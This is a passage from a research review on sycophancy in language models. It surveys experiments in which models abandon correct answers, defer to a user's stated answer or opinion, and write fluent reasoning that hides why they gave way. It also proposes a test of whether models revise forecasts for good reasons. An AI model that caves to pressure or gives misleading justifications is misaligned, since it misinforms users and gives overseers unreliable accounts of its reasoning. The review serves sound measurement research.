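Training may be one reason models give way. Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, then train the model to write more like the preferred ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested which of 23 features predicted people's choices in one dataset of these comparisons. All else being equal, people somewhat preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs, but they also preferred truthful ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this explanation. In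 three datasets, the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Such training could encourage a model to accept a true implication without teaching it to reject a false one.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. It was about 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and about 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

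Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes weren't random. But most models started with more right answers than wrong ones, and changing a wrong answer can produce another wrong one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, yet its accuracy still fell by about 6 points because it had started with 88% right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse.

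Later results vary widely between models. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" raised one model from 169 right answers to 174 and cut another from 133 to 67. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that two small models switched from right answers to wrong ones 42–43% of the time and corrected only 12.5–14% of their wrong answers. One model changed more answers after a bare expression of doubt than after an emotional appeal, while the other changed more after the emotional appeal. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models from two families and found that the rate of switching from right to wrong, relative to the rate of switching from wrong to right, was lower in larger models. The two rates were about equal by 7 or 8 billion parameters.

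A model can also abandon an answer without giving another. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, simple pushback seemed to make one small model switch to wrong answers more often than an emotional appeal did. When abandoned answers were counted too, the emotional appeal had the larger effect, although this difference could be due to chance. A model given a derived number might similarly retreat to 50% or to a vague range. An experimenter who counted only moves to the derived number would miss this.

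### Room to reason

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a model thinks at length before replying. Laban and colleagues limited replies to 200 tokens, but replies to challenges averaged only 67 words, so the limit probably wasn't the main reason for their results. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) varied the limit.

Lee used four small open models: three sizes of Qwen3, with their thinking mode off, and OLMo-2 7B. They answered four-option questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Each trial had four steps:

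1. The model gives its answer at once, with no written reasoning. Lee takes the letter to which it assigns the highest probability.
2. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
3. The model writes a free reply of up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens.
4. Lee adds the words "Final answer" and again takes the most probable letter.

The cave rate is the share of initially right answers that the model abandons, and the correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. The last column is in percentage points, and all other figures except the token limits are percentages.

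| Model and test | Token limit | Accuracy before | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 54.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
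| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0 | 16.9 | 27.3 | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

With a 96-token limit, challenging the Qwen models left their accuracy about the same or slightly lower. With a 1,024-token limit, it raised accuracy in all three Qwen comparisons by more than chance would explain. The longer limit mainly helped the models correct wrong answers and had much less effect on how often they caved. The OLMo results were too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

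The challenge itself may not have caused the improvement. The model wrote no reasoning before its first answer, so the challenge also gave it its first chance to work through the question. Lee didn't compare the challenge with a neutral request to think again, which might have helped just as much. Similarly, if a model first gives a probability without reasoning and then improves it after implication feedback shows it a derived number, the extra reasoning may account for the whole improvement.

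Even with 1,024 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. OLMo opened about 80% of its replies on MMLU by conceding to the user, but it abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. A reply that begins "You're right" is therefore poor evidence that a model has accepted a derived number.

Lee also tried to make the models firmer by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, a method called activation steering. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, steering at one strength reduced its cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced its correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Making a model resist unjustified challenges this way could also make it ignore true implications.

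### When a challenge helps

The effect of a challenge on accuracy depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the cave rate and c the correction rate. The challenge spoils a share a × k of all the answers and repairs a share (1 − a) × c, so the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a) × c − a × k

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with 1,024 tokens, this gives

0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.057

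In 1,000 questions, the challenge repairs about 147 answers and spoils about 90, for a gain of 5.7 percentage points. The challenge improves accuracy whenever (1 − a) × c is larger than a × k, which means that

a < c / (c + k)

This break-even accuracy is 76% for Qwen3-4B with the longer limit, well above its actual accuracy of 66%, so the challenge helps. With the 96-token limit, break-even is 59% and the challenge lowers accuracy. For the two small models that gave up over 40% of their right answers, break-even is about 23% and 25%. A challenge would lower the accuracy of almost any useful model that changed its answers at similar rates.

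The formula is true by definition, so it predicts a result only when the cave and correction rates are already known. Rates measured on one test may not hold on another. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Qwen3-4B's break-even accuracy was 93%.

A similar calculation shows the risk of challenging one forecast in a set, although forecasts aren't simply right or wrong. Suppose only one of the three conflicting factory answers is faulty. A questioner who picks one at random has a two-thirds chance of challenging a sound answer, so the challenge does more good than harm only if the correction rate is more than twice the cave rate. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B's correction rate was about 3.2 times its cave rate with the longer limit, but only 1.5 times with the shorter one.

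### Disagreement and supplied answers

A user who says "No, it's Paris" both disagrees and supplies an answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the two by keeping the start of each conversation the same and changing only the user's next message. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. The model initially answered 119 of them correctly.

| User's message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
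|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again, advising no change unless sure | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Agrees and asks again | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives the correct one | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives a wrong one | 30 | 0 | 44.5% |

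Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because the user supplies another one, not because the user disagrees. This largely holds when the model's first answer is wrong. When the user stated the correct answer, the model corrected 70% of its errors, and adding an accusation raised this only to 80%. But disagreement alone made the model abandon 60% of its right answers, nearly as many as a stated wrong answer did, and it didn't help the model correct its errors. The model also seemed to abandon some right answers after the user stated the correct one, but most of these cases were probably scoring errors, because the original and new answers were both acceptable.

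The low repair rate after bare disagreement seems to conflict with Lee's results, but Tran mostly asked for brief answers. Trivia also depends on recall, so longer reasoning might not have helped much.

Hedging barely weakened the effect of supplying an answer. When the user said "I think it's" followed by the correct answer, 29.5% of all answers changed from wrong to right, compared with 4.5% when the user said "I think you might be off". Some models were much more selective than Qwen2.5-7B about which corrections they accepted. Microsoft's Phi-4 corrected 50 of its roughly 60 wrong answers when the user rejected them and supplied the right ones, but it abandoned only 8 of about 140 right answers when the user rejected them and supplied wrong ones.

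A derived number is also an answer supplied to the model. If the model treats it like an answer to a trivia question, it may accept a false 0.06 about as readily as a true 0.24. But the model can check a derived number by multiplying 0.30 by 0.80, so it may be better at telling true ones from false ones, though Tran's experiment doesn't test this.

Tran also studied errors that models did not correct when asked again. After further requests, Qwen2.5-7B had corrected two of 81 such errors by the fifth turn, and it corrected none in a fresh chat. In a second experiment with four models, the user supplied a sentence of evidence instead. The models corrected 67–76% of their errors when the sentence contained the correct answer and at most 12% when it didn't. This suggests that a questioner who shows a model its 0.30, 0.80 and 0.15 without stating the implied 0.24 will see fewer revisions. Those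 revisions would be better evidence of reconsideration, though, because the model would have to work out the implication itself.

### Doubt and contrary opinions in newer models

Newer models also respond differently to doubt than to a stated alternative. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They showed each model a question, its earlier answer and one line from a user, then asked for the answer again. A control omitted only the user's line, so the difference between the two conditions is the effect of that line.

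The first test used 240 short moral dilemmas, so changes of verdict can't be scored as right or wrong. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 and 15 points respectively. Across ten of the models, how readily a model gave way to one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to how readily it gave way to the other. Claude Opus 5 didn't move under either challenge.

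A model's reaction to "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor guide to how it will react to "your answers imply 0.24". Its reaction to a stated contrary opinion should be a better guide, since the opinion and the implied number both give the model a specific answer to move to. If the control only expressed doubt, GPT-5 mini would look firm, and an experimenter might then mistake its deference to a supplied number for a response to the implication.

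The effects were about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's repeated answers were divided than on those where it always gave the same answer. Forecasts may resemble the divided cases, because a model's stated probability often changes between runs. If so, derived numbers could change forecasts more than they change answers to questions of settled fact.

Huang and Zhang also asked six of the models to track two counters through a simple program and say whether one of them passed a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its replies without a challenge, but in 70–91% after four of the six polite challenges, and 85–94% of those worked replies were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing working, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. A model like Sonnet 4.6 might do the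 multiplication and reject a false 0.06, while one like Haiku 4.5 might accept it.

### Wrong answers with arguments

Users often give reasons for disagreeing. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options on 2,052 MMLU questions. They then asked a model each question in a fresh session and, if it answered correctly, showed it one of these arguments, saying only that the reasoning supported another choice.

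Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged right answers from seven models, all with their reasoning modes switched off. The share of these answers that the models abandoned ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Longer arguments made little difference on average. They designed the message to avoid social pressure, but telling a model that reasoning supports another choice still implies that its answer may be wrong. Because they challenged only right answers, the results don't show whether a model that abandoned many of them would have accepted good arguments just as readily.

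Arguments from other models were about as effective on average as a model's own, with flip rates of 48.6% and 50.2%. Differences between the challenged models explained 77% of the variation in this part of the study, and those between the models that wrote the arguments explained 12%. The writer still mattered on individual questions, since the average flip rate rose to 61.5% when Nikeghbal and colleagues chose the most effective argument for each one. A questioner who tried several ways of deriving a number and kept the most persuasive one might likewise get more revisions without having a better case.

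The models abandoned 21% of their right answers in elementary mathematics, the lowest rate, and 81% on moral disputes, the highest. Implication feedback involves both calculation and judgment, so a model may resist a false claim that 0.30 × 0.80 is 0.06 but give way easily on whether to change the 0.30, the 0.80 or the 0.15.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested how eight models responded to wrong suggestions on 20 counterintuitive probability exercises, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one exercise, three doors hide a valuable sheep, an ordinary sheep and a car. A contestant who wants the valuable sheep picks a door, and the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one. The host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant's door hides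 the valuable one, but had only an even chance of doing so if it hides the car. Staying therefore has a two-thirds chance of winning. Several models advised switching, which is the solution to the better-known Monty Hall problem.

Without suggestions, the models scored 59% on average. Avena and colleagues then added a section to the prompt giving the user's "take" on the answer, in one of three forms:

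| Suggestion in the prompt | Average relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer alone | 11% |
| A wrong answer with a justification the researchers invented | 7% |
| A wrong answer with a justification from a model that had made that mistake | 34% |

A relative fall of 34% would lower a score from 59% to about 39%. The invented justifications lowered scores no more than the bare answers did, so adding an argument doesn't automatically make a wrong answer more persuasive. The model-written justifications may have worked better because they contained mistakes typical of models. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly prevent these drops.

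The suggestion came with the question, so the models had no earlier answer to defend. Even so, the result suggests that a derived number is most likely to mislead when another AI model has written a plausible but faulty derivation. A derivation can be faulty even if its arithmetic is correct. For example, the 1 in 193 chance could be calculated correctly from an unstated assumption that costs are normally distributed.

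### Attachment to an earlier answer

Models can also be too reluctant to change their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The researchers let Gemma see its first answer in some cases and replaced it with "xx" in others.

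Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When Gemma received advice that contradicted its answer, the rates were 39% and 85%. Showing the answer no longer had this effect when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the answer came from another model. Simple copying doesn't seem to explain the effect, because Gemma changed a wrong answer planted by the researchers 74.5% of the time in an easy test of which number was even.

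The same model overreacted to contrary advice. Suppose it gives its answer a probability of 0.70, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time chooses the other option. By Bayes' theorem, the probability should fall to 0.50. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's average reaction to opposing advice was about 2.6 times as large as it should have been, which would lower the probability in this example to 0.18. Its reaction to supporting advice was roughly the right size. A model that doesn't change its stated probability after hearing an implication may therefore be giving too much weight to its first answer, and one that does may be overreacting, so neither response alone shows good judgment.

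Models also report more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers either as their own replies or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher for answers presented as their own. The difference ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. Putting the answer in the user's message also made the models' confidence a better guide to whether the answer was right.

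*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect with errors in reasoning. The researchers planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own thoughts and asked the model to check its work. In some conditions they also repeated the false step, labelled as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the model's memory. In ten of twelve settings, the most effective of these labels had a clear effect, making the models explicitly reject the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Part of the increase may come from repeating the error as a separate statement. The final answers didn't become more accurate, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error.

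Written reasoning can also make a model stick to its answer. When Huang and Zhang planted full derivations in Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier replies, the model became less likely to abandon right answers under pressure. Flawed derivations made it less likely to correct wrong answers when the user expressed doubt, although it still corrected many of them. The effect on right answers was less clear on new problems. A model that has written a paragraph supporting its 0.15 may therefore be less likely to revise it than one that gave only the number, even if the paragraph is mistaken.

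In implication feedback, both numbers come from the model's own answers, which can favour either one. The model is more likely to keep the 0.15 because it gave that answer earlier, but a user may make the 0.24 more persuasive by pointing out where it came from. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, telling a model that it had written the opposing argument increased the flip rate by 7 points on average, and by almost 19 for Qwen3.5-4B.

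None of these experiments set the two effects against each other. The outcome may depend on where the numbers appear in the conversation. If the model gave its 0.15 earlier in the same chat, that number is in one of its own replies and the 0.24 is in the user's message. If the questioner collected the answers in separate chats, all the numbers are in the user's message, and the model will probably stick to the 0.15 less often. The same true implication could then produce more revisions than it would in a single chat.

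## How can a justified revision be told from agreement?

A single revision rarely shows whether a model had a good reason for it. An experimenter has to compare many revisions with what the same model does when the implication is false, when someone other than the user states it, and when nobody does. Separate experiments have made some of these comparisons for users' opinions, but not for implications of a model's own answers.

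### What a forecaster learns from an implication

Standard Bayesian theory assumes that a rational reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Implication feedback should therefore never change such a reasoner's answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls real reasoners' uncertainty about those consequences "logical uncertainty".

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Garber objects to logical omniscience, the assumption that a rational person knows every logical truth. He points out that Einstein became more confident in general relativity in 1915 because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Einstein already knew about the oddity, which astronomers had discovered over half a century earlier, but he had just learned that his theory implied it. Garber also finds it absurd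 to call people irrational for not knowing the smallest prime number above a million, when nobody calls them irrational for not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops a 1967 idea of Ian Hacking's that treats logical and empirical ignorance alike. On this view, rational people must consider every possibility they haven't yet ruled out by observation or thinking. A logic student about to check a formula with a truth table can reasonably doubt it. Each row that comes out true then gives the student reason for more confidence, just as an observation would.

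*Logical Induction* (2016) relaxes the Dutch-book standard in a similar way. Roughly, it requires only that no efficient algorithm can keep exploiting a reasoner's beliefs. This requirement applies in the long run, so it can't determine whether a particular contradiction is excusable. But it fits the common-sense view that a contradiction hidden among thousands of answers is easier to excuse than one that a single multiplication would reveal.

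A forecaster that never multiplied 0.30 by 0.80 can therefore have a good reason to revise after hearing that the product is 0.24. However, the student can see from the truth table which way to revise, whereas the forecaster could resolve the conflict between 0.30, 0.80 and 0.15 by changing any of the three. Garber raises this problem about a rule that requires people only to restore coherence after they discover an implication. The rule gives very little guidance, because someone could follow it by either raising or lowering their confidence in a belief.

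A revision is justified only if the implication follows from the forecaster's answers and the forecaster has grounds for changing the particular answer it changes.

### Separating deference from evidence

A user's opinion, unlike an implication, may be evidence about the world, so a model can reasonably move towards it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasonable movement from sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, using three versions of each prompt. The first contained no opinion, the second said that someone with a common first name believed the outcome would happen, and the third said that the user believed it.

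Their descriptive measure is the change in log-odds from one version to another. If a model's log-odds change more for the user than for the named outsider, they attribute the difference to sycophancy.

Their normative measure compares the model with its own other answers. They also asked how likely X was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence was if X was true and if it was false. By Bayes' theorem, these answers commit the model to

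P*(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

The Bayesian error is the distance between this probability and the one the model states. The normative measure is how much that error changes when the prompt includes an opinion.

Suppose a model gives the factory a 0.30 chance of opening. It thinks the company would have hired a site manager by now with probability 0.60 if the factory is going to open and 0.20 if it isn't. On learning that the company has hired one, the model is committed to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 0.5625. Its stated answers might be these (invented) ones:

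| Opinion in the prompt | Stated probability | Shift in log-odds from the row above | Bayesian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | 0.0625 |
| An outsider expects the factory to open | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.0125 |
| The user expects the factory to open | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.0875 |

The model had updated too little on the evidence, so the outsider's opinion happens to bring it closer to its own Bayesian answer. The user's opinion then moves it past that answer.

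Atwell and colleagues used three tasks that involve real uncertainty: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether it is acceptable in a particular country. The table shows their results when each model gave one answer at a temperature of 0. The last three columns compare prompts that included the user's opinion with prompts that included no opinion.

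| Model | Shift for an outsider | Further shift for the user | Change in error, all cases | Change in error, model already too high | Change in error, model too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | +0.059 | +0.072 | −0.200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | +0.037 | +0.213 | −0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | −0.032 | +0.081 | −0.355 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | +0.016 | +0.068 | −0.168 |
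| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.012 | +0.097 | −0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | +0.004 | +0.032 | −0.091 |

Every model shifted more when the opinion was the user's than when it was an outsider's, but the share of the shift specific to the user varied greatly. GPT-4o mini's total shift would take it from 50% to about 60%, and most of that shift also occurred when the opinion was an outsider's. An experimenter who tested only the user's opinion would have attributed the whole shift to deference to the user. Llama 3.2 1B's total shift would take it from 50% to 76%, and essentially all of that was specific to the user.

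The last two columns cover cases in which the model moved towards the user. If its answer was already too high, moving up necessarily increased the error. The final column, where the models had started too low, matters more for implication feedback. In those cases the user's opinion reduced their error on average, so models can become more consistent with their own probabilities just by agreeing with the user.

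These changes are mostly small compared with the errors the models made anyway. With no opinion in the prompt, the typical error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. The Bayesian answer also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that sensibly trusted a well-informed user would appear to make an error.

Atwell and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors, first by recalibrating the answers. Suppose events to which the model gives 30% happen only 20% of the time. The correction lowers its initial probability to 0.20, which multiplies the odds by 0.58, and applies the same factor to its odds after the evidence. In the factory example, the stated 0.50 becomes 0.37 and the Bayesian answer falls from 0.56 to 0.43. Correcting only the initial probabilities increased the average error, while also correcting those given after the evidence reduced it. But the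 method multiplies the stated and Bayesian odds by the same factor, so the gap between them in log-odds stays the same, except where an answer is exactly 0 or 1. The error falls only because the same gap in log-odds can be a smaller difference in probability on another part of the scale, not because the model has become better at updating.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. BayesSFT trained it on 600 of its own most Bayesian answers, with the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. BayesDPO trained it to prefer the more Bayesian of two candidate answers. Both methods reduced the Bayesian error and the extra shift for the user, which fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO. But the shift for an outsider rose from about zero to 0.66 with BayesSFT and 0.29 with BayesDPO, so training a model not to defer to users can evidently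 leave it deferring to other people. When they sampled five answers per question instead of one, the total shift was larger after BayesSFT (0.77) than in the untrained model (0.51).

### Sycophancy as a kind of updating

If outsiders' opinions also change models' answers, seeking the user's approval can't be the whole explanation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) that sycophancy about facts is a fault in a generally useful process called in-context updating, in which a model revises an answer to reflect new information in the conversation. In their view, a sycophantic model treats the user's bare assertion as stronger evidence than it is.

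In one study, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with an added sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The models followed experts and textbooks far more often than users, and users more often than unnamed acquaintances. They also followed a source more often when the prompt listed a higher past accuracy for it. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the professor's.

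When Shapira and colleagues then told the models that only a private grader would see their answers, the user's false belief had about the same effect as when the user would see them. In a separate task, they checked that the models could use information about who would see their answers. So a model that adopts a user's 0.24 may simply be treating it as information. That doesn't make the revision a considered one, because the model might treat a false 0.06 the same way.

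The models that deferred least to users also tended to update least on better sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake and the other half were wrong, so a model that accepted all the correct ones and no others would have adopted 50%. Opus 5 must therefore have rejected at least 46% of the reliable sources' correct suggestions, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of their wrong ones. Neither model was good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, but Opus 5 would look much better on a test that measured only sycophancy.

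Prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources. To find out why, Shapira and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for weights, the numbers that training adjusts, that support sycophancy. They estimated the effect of setting a weight w to zero as

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the model's loss on a sycophantic reply, which is higher when the reply is less likely. They set 1,000 high-scoring weights to zero, out of billions, after excluding those that mattered most for ordinary answers. Sycophancy fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

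In another search, which used only examples of updating on reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights matched those from the search for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours seem to rely on only some of the same weights. It may be possible to train a model to resist unsupported claims without making it ignore well-supported ones, but Shapira and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

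A low sycophancy score can be a sign of stubbornness. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) acknowledges this limitation of its measure. The measure screens out prompts that contain new evidence, then compares the confidence expressed in the model's reply with the confidence expressed in the user's prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 28 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 1. A score of 28 means that the model moves 28% as far as the user in log-odds. If the user's apparent belief rose from 30% to 70%, an otherwise undecided model with that score would go from about 44% to 56%.

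All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task than when they asked a question. GLM-5.2 rose to 70 and Claude Fable 5 to 19. If the same is true of implication feedback, telling a model to "make these forecasts consistent with 0.24" will produce more agreement than asking it "what do you now think of these forecasts?"

### Reading the model's reasons

Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable substitute for these comparisons. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made, and models can also write convincing justifications for answers they took from the user.

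Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six older models on about 3,000 factual questions and 3,000 questions of opinion. They suggested an answer in the prompt and had each model reply either at once or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how often the models adopted a wrong answer to factual questions they had answered correctly without a suggestion.

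| Model | User's suggestion, no reasoning | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, no reasoning | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

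Reasoning made five of the models less sycophantic but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more so. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that in all three models it covers, a user's false belief turned a correct answer into an uncertain one less often with reasoning, but turned an uncertain answer into the user's wrong one more often. Forecasts start out uncertain, so they may be more like the second case.

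Feng and colleagues also studied what three of the models wrote when they gave in to a suggested answer. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one. Less often, it contained a calculation error or an invented fact. On questions of opinion, the models mostly wrote one-sided arguments that left out the drawbacks of the suggested answer. The text was also uninformative when reasoning had overcome the suggestion, because it usually didn't mention the suggestion.

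A model's reasoning can change its answer, rather than just justify one it has already settled on. Feng and colleagues used internal states to estimate which answer the models favoured at successive points in the text, and found that the preference often shifted. But a reader may not be able to tell from the text why it did.

If a user falsely tells a model that its answers imply a probability of 0.06, the model might write that 0.30 × 0.80 is 0.06, or calculate 0.24 and report 0.06 anyway. A reader could spot either mistake. The model's response is harder to judge if the user correctly tells it that its answers imply a conditional probability of 0.50, and it gives four reasons to expect a small factory. Each reason could be sound, but the model might have given equally sound reasons to expect a large factory if the user had presented the 0.80 as settled.

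Experimenters can still count visible signs of mere agreement, as *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) does for models that interpret images. One sign is that a model reaches the right answer and then switches to the user's without citing new visual evidence. In a test of implication feedback, the equivalent would be calculating 0.24 and then reporting 0.06.

### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal, and all the results given for it are invented. The experimenter would first collect several hundred sets of related forecasts about events that will be settled within a few months. The model would answer each question several times in separate sessions. For each set with a clear clash, a new chat would show the model its answers, state what they imply and ask what it now thinks of each one. The message would vary in four ways:

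- **True or false.** As in the suggested test of human experts, some messages give the true 0.24 and others an equally distant false number, 0.06.
- **Source.** The message attributes the calculation to the user, to a calculator or to nobody.
- **Fixed numbers.** The message treats two of the three answers as settled and derives the third, so the true figure is 0.24 for the joint probability, 0.50 for the conditional or 0.1875 for the chance of opening.
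- **Plain re-ask.** Some messages show the model its answers and ask for them again, without any implied number.

Sometimes an equally distant false number is impossible. The true 0.50 is 0.30 below the stated 0.80, but a probability can't be 0.30 above 0.80 because it would exceed 1. The experimenter could match the distances in log-odds instead, which gives a false figure of 0.94.

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) has the closest existing design. It varied evidence and social pressure independently while keeping the claim the same, such as whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The measured effect of pressure on the actions that Qwen3-8B recommended depended on the control message. Pressure seemed to have no effect (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1) compared with a message that encouraged attention to evidence, but it had a clear effect (0.26) compared with a neutral message. The plain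 re-ask should therefore be neutral too, with no advice to think carefully or to keep the original answers.

In simulations where they knew the right answer, Guo and Cui could not distinguish following the pressure from a general drift when they applied pressure in only one direction. The proposed test should therefore include as many true numbers above the model's stated answers as below them. Otherwise, a model that tended to raise its forecasts on a second look would seem to be following the implications.

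The experimenter should also record every final answer. When Guo and Cui told Gemma 3 12B to resist pressure, its average movement in the requested direction fell by 9 percentage points, but its total movement grew by about 7 points because some answers moved the opposite way. In the factory test, the most informative response to a false 0.06 would be a move to 0.24, because the model would have had to do the calculation itself and reject the number it was given.

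The experimenter needs repeated answers because some models' answers to the same prompt vary widely. Across Guo and Cui's prompts, the median standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's repeated probabilities was nearly 12 percentage points, while Qwen3-8B's was zero. The experimenter should also check individual pairs of answers, since opposite errors can cancel in an average.

### What to measure afterwards

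Whether the model adopts the stated number is only the first result to record. Three further measures would help show whether it had reconsidered.

The experimenter could test the revision by asking about implications not yet mentioned to the model. If the model raises its probability that the factory opens with over 1,000 staff from 0.15 to 0.24, it should give a 0.76 chance that this does not happen. It should also give at least a 0.24 chance that the factory opens with over 500. A model can get both right within the chat by working from its new answer, so passing is weak evidence of reconsideration, but failing would suggest that it had changed one number without adjusting the others.

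**Persistence in a fresh session.** Since the correction won't carry over to a new session, the experimenter could copy in the model's written reasons, after removing every number and any mention of the user. If those reasons support the revision, the new forecasts should move in the same direction. The experimenter would need to run the same test on revisions towards false numbers. If the reasons for those moved the new forecasts just as much, persistence would show only that the model writes persuasive arguments.

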